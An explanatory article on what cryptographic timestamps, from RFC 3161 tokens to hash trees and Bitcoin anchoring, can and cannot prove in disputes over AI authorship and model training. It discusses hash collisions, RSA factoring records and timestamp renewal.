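# What Cryptographic Timestamps Can and Cannot Prove in Disputes over AI and Authorship

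## What is being proved in a dispute over AI and authorship

A cryptographic timestamp is evidence that a particular digital file existed no later than a particular time. The idea dates from 1991, when Haber and Stornetta's *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* proposed dating the data itself rather than the disk or paper that carries it. The scheme was meant to stop users from back-dating or forward-dating a document, even with the timestamping service's help. Since then, people have mostly used timestamps for routine tasks. Software companies use them to show that they signed a program before somebody stole their signing key, and archivists use them to show that nobody has altered their records. With the arrival of generative AI, writers now also offer timestamps to show that they wrote something first, that they and not a machine wrote it, or that a model learned from their work. Starling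 Lab's *Time for Trusted Timestamping* (2024) recommended timestamps for showing that a picture is older than the software that could have generated it.

Suppose a writer finishes an essay and timestamps the file on 3 March 2025 without showing it to anyone. She posts the essay online on 10 March. In October a company releases an AI model with a training cut-off in June 2025, meaning its training data contains no text from after June. Someone asks the model a question, and it produces a passage much like one in the essay. The writer's timestamp is valid and predates the model's release by seven months, but how much it helps her depends on what she wants to prove.

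The statement "I wrote it first and the model took it" combines at least nine claims, and most of them can be false while others are true.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | How it could fail in the essay case |
|---|---|---|
| The file existed by 3 March | A timestamp from a source that the writer could not back-date | The timestamping service's clock was wrong, or a thief had its key |
| The file is unchanged | A match between today's file and the timestamped one | She fixed a typo later and kept only the corrected copy |
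| She held the file | A signature with a key tied to her, account records, a witness | A friend made the timestamp and sent her the file in April |
| She wrote it | Drafts, edit logs, notes, letters, testimony | She timestamped somebody else's essay |
| No AI wrote it | A record of the whole of the writing, or a date before capable tools existed | She pasted in two paragraphs from a chatbot in February |
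| It is original | Comparison with earlier works, and signs of creative choice | She followed an older essay sentence by sentence |
| Someone copied it | Access to the text, and a likeness that chance or a shared source does not explain | Both passages go back to the same magazine article |
| The developer trained the model on it | The developer's data records, or a statistical test of the model | The developer's crawler never visited her site |
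| The training changed what the model produces | A comparison with a model that learned from the same data without the essay | The model would have produced the passage anyway |

Cryptography can come close to settling whether the file existed by a given date and whether anyone has changed it since. It helps somewhat in showing who held the file. For the other six claims, a timestamp can at most establish the order of events, and the rest must come from other evidence.

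### Digests and signatures

A digest, also called a hash, is a short value of fixed length that a program computes from a file. A toy version might number the letters from A = 1 to Z = 26 and add them up, so that CAT gives 3 + 1 + 20 = 24. Changing the C to a B lowers the total to 23, which exposes the change. But ACT also adds up to 24, so a cheat could swap one word for the other undetected. Real digests must prevent such swaps. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) defines the required function as one that compresses documents of any length to a fixed length, and for which nobody can feasibly find two different documents with the same result.

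SHA-256, a widely used function of this kind, turns any file into 64 characters. The text "Hello World!" gives a digest beginning 7f83b165. Changing the W to lowercase gives one beginning c0535e4b, and adding an invisible line break to the end of the original text gives one beginning 03ba204e. The writer must therefore keep the exact file. If her word processor saves the essay again with a new internal date, the digest will no longer match, even if the text is unchanged. Forensic firms rely on this sensitivity. According to the legal blog Letters Blogatory, they compute the digest of a copied hard drive so that they can later show a court that items from the copy are identical to those on the original.

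Nobody can reconstruct a document from its digest. The writer could therefore timestamp her essay and still keep it secret for a week, because only the digest had to leave her computer. A digest published while the text is withheld is called a commitment. Once the text is released, anyone can check that it matches the digest.

A digital signature ties a digest to whoever holds a secret number. The signer keeps a private key and shares a matching public key. In a toy version of RSA, one of the standard schemes, the private key is 7, the public key is 3, and everyone knows the number 33. To sign CAT, whose digest is 24, the signer raises 24 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, which is 18. Anyone can check the signature with the public key by cubing 18 to get 5,832 and dividing by 33, which leaves 24, the digest of CAT. A forger who doesn't have the private key would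 have to find 18 some other way. That takes a minute with numbers this small, but real keys run to hundreds of digits.

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed this exact digest. It does not show that the signer wrote the text, because a publisher or a thief can also sign an essay. Starling Lab points out that once a key leaks, a third party could have made any signature that lacks a trustworthy date. In one common kind of timestamp, a time-stamping authority (TSA) signs the digest together with the current time. Another kind, anchoring, places the digest in a public blockchain.

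### The latest possible date and the earliest

The timestamp of 3 March shows that the essay existed by that date. Nobody can compute a file's digest without having the file, so, as Bayer and colleagues put it, "a hash value must follow its associated document in time." But the timestamp would look the same whether she finished the essay that morning or in 2015. JamieWeb's *Proof Of Timestamp* gives the example of a ten-year-old file, whose owner can put it into a blockchain today and prove only that it existed by today.

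A cryptographic timestamp shows that a document existed by a certain date. People often expect it to show that the document is no older than that date, perhaps because the best-known dating method works that way. When a kidnapper photographs a hostage with the day's newspaper, the headlines show that the picture is no older than the paper. Benaloh and de Mare (1992), in *Efficient Broadcast Time-Stamping*, recall that researchers long thought this was the only bound anyone could prove. To show that something happened *before* a date, the prover would seemingly have to forget everything learned since. They remark that a hostage holding the Magna Carta is not convincing evidence of a kidnapping in 1215. Haber and Stornetta solved the problem by reversing the flow of information, so that other people record a digest of the document and cannot later replace it.

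Using both methods can show that a file was created between two dates. To establish the earlier date, the writer needs a fresh public value that nobody could have known in advance, such as a headline or the digest of the latest block in the Bitcoin ledger, which JamieWeb prefers. NIST, the US standards institute, runs a service that produces such values. Its *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* describes a source that issues a new 512-bit random string about once a minute, signs and dates each one, and chains them together so that anyone can look up an old value and check it. If the writer had pasted the value for noon on 2 March at the foot of her essay before timestamping it on 3 March, she could show that the finished file was created between those two times.

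The bound covers the file but not necessarily the sentences in it, because she could have pasted the value under an essay she wrote years before. Leichter (2014), in *Best internet crypto clock*, a message to a cryptographers' mailing list, argues that attaching a fresh value to a string of bits can never prove that nobody knew the string earlier. Using the value as an input avoids this problem. Another message in the same exchange, also headed *Best internet crypto clock*, gives the example of an experiment that needs random numbers. The experimenter takes the beacon's values for noon, runs the experiment and timestamps the results at one o'clock, so the run must have happened within that hour.

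Essays seldom have inputs of this sort, but their subject matter can help date them. A paragraph that quotes a speech from 1 March cannot be older than the speech, though the paragraphs around it can. A writer who claims to have been first needs to prove only the latest date on which the text could have been written. The earliest possible date matters to someone like a student who must show that she did her coursework this term instead of reusing an old paper.

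### Originality, ideas, novelty and the training cut-off

Copyright requires *originality*. A work must come from its author and show some creative choice, though in most countries very little is enough. It does not have to be the first of its kind. If two people independently write the same short poem, each poem can be original.

Copyright protects an author's *expression*, which includes wording and can include detailed structure, but anyone may use the underlying *idea*, method or fact. If the model repeated the writer's sentences, she has an arguable copyright claim, but if it repeated only her thesis, she probably does not, even with a good timestamp.

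*Novelty* is a stricter requirement from patent law. An invention is novel only if it was not available to the public before the application's relevant date. An inventor who thought of it independently still fails this test if someone else had published it by then. A secret file does not normally count as available to the public, so a method in the essay would have become public when she posted it on 10 March, not on 3 March.

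The *training cut-off* limits what a model could have learned in training. A model with a June cut-off could have been trained on an essay that went online in March, but the cut-off does not show that the developer collected the essay. The cut-off also does not apply to text that reaches the model later, through a web search or a user's prompt.

### The kinds of dispute

An author accused of using AI has to prove that she did not use it, as several novelists tried to do in 2026. Jerry Falade's agents withdrew his debut after a reported two-book deal worth $2.4 million, saying that they could no longer substantiate what he had told them about AI use. According to SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026), a commentary on the affair, he responded with time-stamped drafts, written notes and dated WhatsApp messages. The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*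 reported that Kathryn O'Connor Mertens offered drafts, handwritten notes and research. Her agent had already seen eleven drafts and a notebook of plotting plans, but still told colleagues there was a "significant question-mark" over the novel, in a letter that Kathleen Schmidt reposted.

Better cryptography would not have rescued either author. The dates that a word processor writes into a file are weak evidence, because the file's owner can change them. But proper timestamps on eleven drafts would show only that each draft existed by a certain date, and a chatbot can produce drafts too.

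The Haitian-Canadian novelist Thelyson Orelien had a more promising argument. He said he finished a first draft of more than 300 pages in 2019, years before ChatGPT. A timestamp from 2019 would have been strong evidence for every passage that survived from that draft into the printed book, but it would not have covered the later revisions, where the trouble arose. The Straits Times' *Canada publisher says novelist Thelyson Orelien used AI to write novel* (2026) reports that his publisher, Boreal, had outside analysts examine the working versions, and that they found "traces of AI tags in the metadata" of some documents. Boreal dropped him, while conceding that it did not know how much AI had contributed and probably never would. Orelien denies the allegations.

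In other disputes, two parties claim the same AI-assisted work. Suppose two colleagues share a chatbot account. One writes the prompts, the other edits the output, and each timestamps the finished story under their own name. The earlier timestamp shows who reached the timestamping service first, which does little to settle who deserves credit. Benaloh and de Mare foresaw a related problem, in which a cheat copies a newly posted document and files a rival claim the same day. They proposed encrypting the document, or computing the digest from the text and the authors' names together, so that an onlooker has nothing to copy. Neither remedy stops a colleague who already has the file. Dividing the credit between the two colleagues would require a record of who made which choices.

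The invented essay belongs to a third kind of dispute, in which a writer says that a model took her text or idea. Her essay was on the public web, but sometimes the material allegedly taken was private. Torres (2026), in *No. 025* of the newsletter The Hallway Track, repeats an allegation involving two mathematicians in Dresden, Andreas Thom and Gabor Kun, who reportedly believe that an OpenAI model's proof concerning Gromov's soficity conjecture drew on their own ChatGPT discussions of the problem. Dated notes could show that they had certain ideas before the model's proof appeared, but only OpenAI's records could settle directly whether those conversations entered the training data.

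Finally, people may make rival claims to a result they found with AI. In July 2026, two papers on unclonable encryption, which uses quantum states to stop an eavesdropper from copying a coded message, appeared on a preprint server three hours apart. Hall explains in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* that Seyoon Ragavan of MIT and Amit Sahai of UCLA had heard the same open question earlier that month. Ragavan steered GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in two-hour stretches. Sahai and his co-author Prabhanjan Ananth ran the same model inside a system that helps it pursue and criticise possible solutions. Both papers credit the model with the core ideas. Nobody disputes the exact dates, but they hardly help to decide whether the discoveries were independent.

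The fight over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, was much more bitter. The Pioneer's *OpenAI's maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) gives the chronology. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had collaborated privately for about a year and obtained key results on related equations on 15 August. OpenAI started its own effort on 1 September, after hearing rumours that two famous problems had been solved, and on 5 September its agents proved that a smoothly forced fluid can break down. Both sides announced their results on 8 September, and Buckmaster was 12 hours earlier, according to Quanta Magazine.

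Timestamps on every draft would have confirmed that sequence but would not have settled the dispute. Buckmaster wanted to know whether OpenAI had trained its model on the sessions in which he and Alpöge put their drafts into Codex, the company's coding agent. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes Buckmaster as saying that OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data, but did not answer when he asked again about training. According to Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, the company later said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. Popular AI found no evidence that their private work had trained the model behind the proof.

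## Timestamps signed by a time-stamping authority

The writer of the hypothetical essay needs a timestamp for 3 March that she could not have back-dated. Such timestamps usually come from a time-stamping authority (TSA). Most TSAs follow the internet standard RFC 3161, published as Adams, Cain and colleagues' *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (2001). Content credentials can also carry RFC 3161 timestamps.

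### Getting and checking a token

The writer's software computes the SHA-256 digest of her file and sends it to the TSA with the name of the function and a *nonce*, a large random number that the software will not use again. The request has no field for her name or for any of the text. The TSA checks that it knows the function and that the digest has the right length, and it should refuse a function that it knows to be weak. Beyond that, the protocol forbids it to examine the digest. It adds the time from its clock, signs the result with a key that it uses for nothing else, and returns a signed *token*. The essay's token might contain these values:

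| Field | Value | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Digest and function | SHA-256, 64 characters | Ties the token to one exact file |
| Time | 20250303141507Z | 14:15:07 on 3 March 2025, in universal time |
| Accuracy | 1 second | Puts the true time between 14:15:06 and 14:15:08 |
| Serial number | 4821907 | Distinguishes this token from all others by the same TSA |
| Policy | A reference number | Identifies the rules under which the TSA issued the token |
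| Nonce | The number from the request | Shows that the reply is fresh |

Her software checks that the signature is valid and that the digest and nonce in the reply are the ones it sent. Without the nonce, an eavesdropper could resend an earlier reply for the same file, and she might not notice that the time was out of date.

A verifier can put two tokens in order only if the gap between their times is larger than their stated accuracies added together. Suppose the two colleagues who share a chatbot account stamp their rival versions of the story 1.5 seconds apart, and each token is accurate to one second. The gap is less than two seconds, so a verifier can't tell from the tokens who was first. A TSA can promise that its own tokens always follow the order of their times, however small the gap, but that promise doesn't cover another TSA's tokens.

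In October, the company that released the model might hire an expert to test the writer's token. The expert would take these steps:

1. Compute the SHA-256 digest of the essay and compare it with the one in the token. If the writer has corrected a typo since March, the check fails here.
2. Check the signature on the token with the TSA's public key.
3. Confirm whose key it is. A *certificate*, which another company called a certificate authority signs, names the owner of the key and limits the key to timestamping.
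4. Find out whether the certificate was in force on 3 March, whether anyone has revoked it since, and why.
5. Read the time, allow for the accuracy, and look up the policy.

The expert doesn't need to trust the writer, and the TSA doesn't need to keep a record of her request. If every check succeeds, the expert knows that somebody sent this digest to the TSA by 14:15:08 on 3 March.

The token does not identify the person who requested it. The TSA never sees the text, so it would also have signed the hash of a stolen essay or one that a chatbot wrote. It would even have signed 64 random characters that were not the hash of any file. Some TSAs make their customers log in, but the protocol keeps the customer's identity out of the token. To tie the token to herself, the writer can sign the essay with her own key and have the TSA stamp the signature. Adams and colleagues describe this use in an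 annex. The token would then show that the holder of her key had signed the essay by 3 March, but not that she wrote it.

### When the authority is at fault

The date in a token is only as good as the TSA's clock, its protection of its key and its honesty. The protocol obliges a TSA to use a trustworthy source of time, but lays down no general security rules for running one. Customers are supposed to read the TSA's policy and decide for themselves. (EU law presumes the date correct only for TSAs that meet its "qualified" standard.)

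If a TSA's clock is a day slow, its tokens will have valid signatures but false dates, and nothing in them would reveal the error. A thief who steals the TSA's key can do more damage, because he can sign a token for any file with any date. Adams and colleagues advise against trusting any token signed with a stolen key, even a genuine one, because genuine and forged tokens look the same. A complete log of the tokens the TSA issued might distinguish them. A writer can also protect herself in advance by getting a second token from an unrelated TSA, so that a forger would need to steal two keys.

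Even an honest TSA can invalidate its customers' timestamps by making a mistake when it revokes a certificate. When it retires a key, it revokes the key's certificate and should give a reason, such as that it has closed down. Tokens issued before the revocation then stay valid. If it gives no reason, verifiers must treat every token signed with that key as invalid.

Certificate authorities run a similar business, and some have been hacked or have acted dishonestly. In 2011 an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch company, to issue hundreds of false website certificates. In 2016 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, concluded that the Chinese company WoSign had back-dated certificates to get around a deadline to stop using an old digest function. A time-stamping authority could commit much the same fraud by signing a token with a false date.

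### Linking each timestamp to its neighbours

In 1991, ten years before RFC 3161, Haber and Stornetta considered a service that signs digests with the time. They were not satisfied with it because a dishonest service could still sign a false date. Their solution depends on nobody being able to predict which digests other customers will send.

Suppose the writer's request is number 1042. Number 1041 came from a bank stamping its ledger, and number 1043 will come from a laboratory stamping a notebook. The writer's certificate contains the digest, time and customer number for both her request and the bank's, plus a further digest that ties the bank's entry to everything before it. Once the laboratory's request arrives, the service tells the writer which customer made it.

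A sceptic who suspects the writer of conspiring with the service can ask the laboratory for its certificate, which must contain the writer's digest. If he suspects the laboratory too, he can ask customer 1044, and so on. The service cannot post-date the essay to June, because the certificate would need digests that customers have not yet sent. It also cannot backdate an October essay to March, because the laboratory and all later customers already have certificates that do not include that essay. To insert it, the service would need a second input that gives the same digest as an existing one. The only remaining fraud is to invent a chain of false customers "long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger that one anticipates."

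The scheme requires customers to keep their certificates and answer questions from strangers, perhaps decades later. Haber and Stornetta reduced this burden by linking each request to several neighbouring requests, so that a sceptic needs to find only one of the customers who made them. Linking also dates a request only to the interval between the requests immediately before and after it, which is imprecise when a service has few customers.

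Their second scheme needs no central service. The essay's digest seeds a random-number generator, which picks a set of users as witnesses, and each witness signs the digest and the time. The writer cannot choose friendly witnesses, because changing the selection means changing the essay. If half of all users were willing to cheat and the scheme picked 100 witnesses, she would have to try about 2<sup>100</sup> versions of the essay before all 100 were cheats. The drawback is that 100 strangers must be online and willing to reply.

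Checking a long chain link by link is slow, and in 1992 Bayer and colleagues replaced the chain with a tree. The service combines the digests of two documents into one new digest, combines that with the result for another pair, and continues until a single digest covers everything it received in, say, a day. To prove that her essay was among a million documents, the writer needs to keep only the essay and 20 other digests, along with a note of the order in which to combine them. (Blockchain timestamps use the same method, under the name of Merkle proofs.)

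Bayer and colleagues proposed printing the day's final digest in a newspaper advertisement. Libraries would then keep copies on microfilm in many places, and a forger would have to replace them all. According to a message that May (1994) quoted on a mailing list, developers were turning the idea into a business. They planned to complete a tree more than once a minute and to open their service by the end of that summer. Neither they nor their correspondent knew of any court that had tested such evidence. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020), a company called Surety has used the scheme since 1995, and photographs from 2018 show Haber with the current digest in The New York Times.

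A sceptic with a printed digest no longer has to trust the service, because he can recompute the path from the essay to the top of the tree and compare the result with the newspaper. Haber and Stornetta, in *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*, say that the scheme's security depends on the digest function and on certain digests remaining reliably available. The scheme needs no secret key that could be stolen. But the printed digest proves only that the essay existed by the day the newspaper came out, unless someone independent kept a record of the finer times. Most people who want a timestamp get an RFC 3161 token, which is more convenient because the verifier needs only the file, the token and the certificates.

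### How a digest function fails

Cryptographic methods weaken as computers get faster and mathematicians find better attacks. Haber and Stornetta pointed out that breaking a timestamping method can cast doubt on every timestamp already issued with it, whereas in many other uses a break affects only what comes later. For example, if a bank authenticates transfers with a function that somebody breaks in 2030, its transfers from 2029 still stand.

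How much doubt a broken hash function casts on a timestamp depends on the kind of attack. In a *second preimage* attack, someone starts with a given file and finds a different one with the same digest. In a *collision* attack, someone chooses both files and can use any two that share a digest. The toy digest that adds up letters gives CAT and ACT the same result, so ACT is a second preimage for CAT, and the pair is a collision.

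Collisions are far easier to find than second preimages, for the same reason that shared birthdays are common. Among 23 people, the chance that two of them share a birthday is about half. For an even chance that someone shares *your* birthday, you need 253 other people. With SHA-256, a brute-force search would take about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts to find a collision and about 2<sup>256</sup> to find a second preimage.

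A practical second preimage attack would make timestamps unreliable because it would let people backdate documents. In October, a cheat could take the passage that the model produced, build an essay around it, and adjust the essay until its digest matched one that a TSA had signed in March.

A collision attack is more limited, because the cheat has to prepare both files before going to the TSA. She might write one essay predicting that a lawsuit will succeed and another predicting that it will fail, and adjust them until they share a digest. She then has the digest stamped, waits for the verdict and reveals whichever essay was right. To demonstrate this, in 2007 the cryptographers Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger published a single digest as a commitment to their prediction of who would win the 2008 US presidential election. They had prepared 12 documents with that digest, each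 naming a different winner.

The timestamp in such a case is still strictly true, since both essays existed by its date, but it no longer shows that she committed herself to one text. She could often get the same result without a collision, by having both essays stamped separately and never mentioning the one that turned out wrong. The collision is worth the trouble only when other people have seen the digest and believe it represents her only prediction. A collision would not have helped her claim the model's passage, because in March she didn't know what the passage would be. John Kelsey and Tadayoshi Kohno showed how to publish a digest first and fit a document to it later, but their method takes far more work than finding a collision.

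A cheat also needs two files that look ordinary. Haber and Stornetta estimated that only one in 128<sup>N</sup> of all N-byte strings is acceptable English, so a collision between two plain-text essays would be very hard to arrange. But most people stamp PDFs or word-processor files, which have plenty of room to hide meaningless data.

Timestamping needs protection against collisions more than ordinary signing does, because the suspect is often the person who made the file. Someone stamping a file may prefer a weak digest function, whereas, as Haber and Stornetta noted, someone signing her own letter has every reason to use a sound one.

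#### MD5, SHA-1 and SHA-256

MD5, which Ronald Rivest designed in 1991, produces 128-bit digests and was once the most common hash function. Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues published collisions for it in 2004. In 2008, researchers used about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles to create two certificates with the same MD5 digest. They got a certificate authority to sign the harmless one, then copied the signature to the other, which let them impersonate any website. In principle, a similar attack on a TSA that signs its tokens using a weak hash function could produce a genuine signature on a false date, but a token leaves the requester much less room for specially prepared data than a certificate does.

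SHA-1, which produces 160-bit digests, was broken in a similar way, but more slowly. Wang's group described a theoretical attack in 2005. In 2017 Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, produced two different PDFs with the same SHA-1 digest, and in 2020 Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin showed that an attacker with tens of thousands of dollars could create two files with the same digest and choose how each one begins. NIST has told US agencies to stop using SHA-1 by the end of 2030. RFC 3161 originally relied on SHA-1 to identify the TSA's certificate within a token. The protocol is still in force, but an update, RFC 5816, allows newer functions for that purpose.

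Nobody has published a practical second preimage attack on either function. An MD5 digest that a newspaper printed in 1999 is therefore still decent evidence that the matching file existed by then. To substitute another file, the owner would have needed to prepare two files with the same digest five years before anyone was known to be able to, and even then both files would date from 1999 or earlier.

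SHA-256 is much more secure. It has been a US standard since 2002, and NIST still approves it. Researchers have found collisions only in reduced versions with about half of its 64 rounds of mixing, and no collision for the full function is publicly known.

### Forged signatures and the factoring of RSA-896

A forged signature does more harm to a token than a collision, because it lets the forger choose the date. In the toy RSA scheme, the public key was 3, the number everyone knows was 33, and the private key was 7. A forger who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the private key. The forger first subtracts one from each factor and multiplies the results, which gives 2 × 10 = 20. Multiplying the private key by 3 and dividing by 20 must leave a remainder of 1, so 7 works, since 3 × 7 = 21. In real RSA, the known number is the product of two enormous primes, and the scheme is secure only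 while nobody can find them.

Someone who factors a TSA's key can do anything a thief who steals it can. For example, a man who had a chatbot write a novel in 2026 could use an old TSA's private key to give it a token dated 2009, when no machine could have written it, and the signature would be mathematically valid. A TSA might notice a theft, but it can't detect factoring, which requires only the public key that the TSA gives to everyone.

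A hobbyist can already factor an old enough RSA key. In *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*, McPherrin (2026) describes searching archived 1990s browsers for weak keys. He found two 512-bit keys belonging to E-Certify, a long-defunct Canadian certificate authority whose certificates Netscape shipped in 1999, and factored them on a desktop computer. E-Certify vouched for websites and email and wasn't a TSA, but the same calculation works on a TSA's RSA key of that length.

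The public record for factoring is much higher, and it rose twice in September 2026. For six years it had been RSA-250, an 829-bit number. Schneier, in *Entries Tagged "RSA"* (2026), estimates that factoring it took the equivalent of roughly 2,700 years on a single processor core, spread over tens of thousands of machines. On 3 September Eric Lu announced the factors of the 862-bit RSA-260, as Cook reports in *New RSA number factored*. Sixteen days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored the 896-bit RSA-896 with the company's model Claude. Weis (2026) gives the two primes in *RSA-896*, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them. According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs), and the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years.

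RSA-896 was a challenge number, so factoring it exposed nobody's key. The result still matters for timestamps because many older TSAs signed with 1024-bit keys, which are not much longer. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), an unofficial monitoring site, attributes the year's records to better engineering rather than new mathematics. It uses the usual formula for the running time of the best public factoring method to estimate that a 2048-bit key would be about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896. By the same formula, a 1024-bit key would be only about 30 times harder. That would take roughly 900 GPU-years, or about a month for a data centre with 10,000 GPUs. The estimate is crude, partly because the last stage of the calculation is hard to spread over many machines, but it implies that a large company or a government could factor such a key. McPherrin also thought this was possible, though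 he knew of nobody who had done it.

Two other results from the autumn concern 1024-bit keys. Schneier discusses an attack that forges signatures without factoring the key. It took 1,380 core-years for a 1024-bit key and works only on signatures that lack the standard padding, but RFC 3161 tokens normally have that padding. In November, Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reported that DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, had reduced the computation needed to forge unpadded signatures and found a way to factor the keys with less computation. Kovacs says keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure, and Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, also considers them out of reach of ordinary computers.

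The writer's token from 2025 should therefore be safe from this kind of attack for now. So should any token from 2019 like the one that would have helped Orelien, the novelist whose publisher accused him of using AI. Websites stopped using 1024-bit keys more than a decade ago, and a reputable TSA would have been using longer ones by 2019. The tokens in doubt are mostly from the 2000s and early 2010s. Few genuine disputes about AI involve texts that old, but a forger who wants a text to look older than AI has good reason to pick such a date. A court or publisher that sees a lone token from 2009 with a 1024-bit signature should now ask for another trace of the file from those years.

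### The December 2026 statement

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI reported a potentially larger problem. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, have always existed, and pose no immediate threat to the public. They do not name the affected algorithms, but they say that NIST's post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected.

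The US government had announced the discoveries three days earlier in two notices. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency, in its own notice, called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information." The other notice, from three agencies including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two.

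Nobody outside the small group with access to the findings can say whether they affect any timestamp. The statement alone doesn't justify dismissing the writer's token, though the token may not stay good for decades. Both companies plan to move their systems to post-quantum methods by the middle of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. RSA signatures were already due for replacement. The monitoring site gives NIST's dates as 2030 for discouraging their use and 2035 for forbidding it.

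### Renewing a timestamp before it fails

The owner of an ageing timestamp can protect it with a newer one. Haber and Stornetta suggested in 1991 that a customer could have her old certificate stamped under a stronger scheme while the old scheme was still secure. Nobody could have forged the certificate before it was restamped, so the new timestamp would preserve the old date.

A year later, Bayer, Haber and Stornetta admitted a mistake in this advice. Stamping the old certificate alone protects the old digest, but if the digest function fails, somebody may be able to produce a different document that matches that digest. The customer must stamp the document and the certificate together, which gives her evidence that this document belonged with that certificate before the function failed.

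Archives now do this under RFC 4998, a standard that Gondrom (2007), in *RFC 4998*, set out with colleagues. An archive builds a tree of digests from its documents and gets a token for the top digest only, so that one request to a TSA can cover an entire collection. It can later delete one document without spoiling the proof for the rest. Brandner and Hunter (2004), in *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)*, an early draft of the standard, distinguish a simple and a complex form of renewal. Bouncy Castle's *Class ERSEvidenceRecord*, the manual for a widely used programming library, explains when to use each:

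- *Timestamp renewal* is for a weakening signature. The archive computes a digest of the old token and has a TSA sign it with a newer method. It doesn't need to touch the documents.
- *Hash-tree renewal* is for a weakening digest function. The archive goes back to the documents, computes new digests of them together with their old tokens, and has those stamped.

If RSA signatures start to look unsafe in 2029 while SHA-256 is still sound, the writer can have her 2025 token re-signed with a post-quantum method in seconds. If SHA-256 starts to weaken in 2040, she will need the exact file from 3 March 2025. The TSA cannot supply it because it received only the digest. She should also keep the TSA's certificates and revocation lists from that time, since a later verifier will want to check that the signing key was valid.

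The owner must renew a timestamp before the old method fails. IETF's *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)*, a later draft of the same standard, requires the new timestamp to cover the data and its old timestamps before anyone has compromised the methods behind them. For example, a genuine token from 2009 might have a 1024-bit signature. If its owner renewed it in 2015, a verifier can accept the 2009 date because nobody was known to be able to forge the token in 2015. If the owner first renews it in 2030, the new token will show only that the old one existed in 2030, by which time a forger could have made it, and later renewals can't prove an earlier date.

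This leaves the verifier to decide when a method failed, which is not always clear. For SHA-1, a cautious verifier might choose 2005, when the theoretical attack appeared, and a less cautious one 2017, when two colliding files were published. Attackers may also be ahead of the published research. The makers of Flame, spyware discovered in 2012, had forged a Microsoft certificate with a kind of MD5 collision attack that no academic had described. The date is even harder to determine for the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found, because the companies are withholding the exact dates of discovery, and anyone could in principle have found the flaws earlier.

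When nobody knows the date a timestamping method failed, the best protection is a second timestamp that does not depend on that method. Haber and Stornetta observed that their chain fixes the order of documents even if nobody signs anything. If the writer's digest had also gone into a tree whose top digest appeared in a newspaper in March 2025, a forger with every TSA's private key still could not add an essay to that tree.

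## Timestamps anchored in a blockchain

Few newspapers will print a writer's digest, but a writer can publish it in a public blockchain instead. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers copy and extend, one block of entries at a time. Each block contains the digest of the block before it, so a change to an old block would show up in all the later ones. Anchoring a file means placing its digest, or a value computed from many digests, in a block. The date doesn't depend on anyone's signature, so stealing a TSA's private key, or deriving it by factoring, doesn't help a forger.

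Most people who anchor files use Bitcoin. Its *miners* compete to add blocks by trying one number after another until the digest of the block's header, an 80-byte summary, falls below a target. The network needs about ten minutes per block on average, but anyone can check the winning number with a single calculation. This method is called *proof of work*.

### From a file to a block

Putting every digest into Bitcoin separately would be expensive. *Stampery Blockchain Timestamping Architecture (BTA)* (Sánchez de Pedro Crespo and Cuende García, 2016), which describes a commercial service, gives a fee of about $3.12 per transaction in late 2017, so a million files would have cost over $3 million. Services therefore combine the digests in a tree like the one Bayer and colleagues proposed in 1992, now called a *Merkle tree*, and pay for one transaction.

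Suppose the writer's essay shares a tree with a bank's ledger, a laboratory's notebook and a photograph, and their toy digests are 24, 26, 45 and 27. To combine two digests, the service multiplies the left one by 3, adds the right one and keeps the last two digits.

| What the service combines | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Essay and ledger | 3 × 24 + 26 = 98 | 98 |
| Notebook and photograph | 3 × 45 + 27 = 162 | 62 |
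| The two results | 3 × 98 + 62 = 356 | 56, the *root* |

Only the root goes into Bitcoin. To prove that her essay was in the tree, the writer needs 26 and 62 and a note that each belongs on the right. A verifier starts from the essay's digest, works out 98 and then 56, and finds 56 in the ledger. The laboratory's proof is 27 on the right, then 98 on the left. Combining 98 and 62 in the wrong order would give 84, so a proof must record the order. If the writer swaps in a different essay with the digest 23, the same steps lead to 95 and then 47 instead of 56, so the proof fails.

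A real tree works the same way with SHA-256. *Bitcoin-Anchored Temporal Proof for Transparency Services* (Fassbender, 2026), a draft internet standard by the operator of an anchoring service, gives the values for a tree of four short strings. The first two entries begin with aafc3638 and 7306ab5d, and they combine into a value that begins with 034dd422.

Each doubling of the number of documents adds one digest to a proof, so a proof for one of 1,048,576 documents needs 20 digests. At 32 bytes each, they take up 640 bytes. Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive* describes a project that anchored 750 million files. If they had all gone into one tree, each proof would have needed 30 digests.

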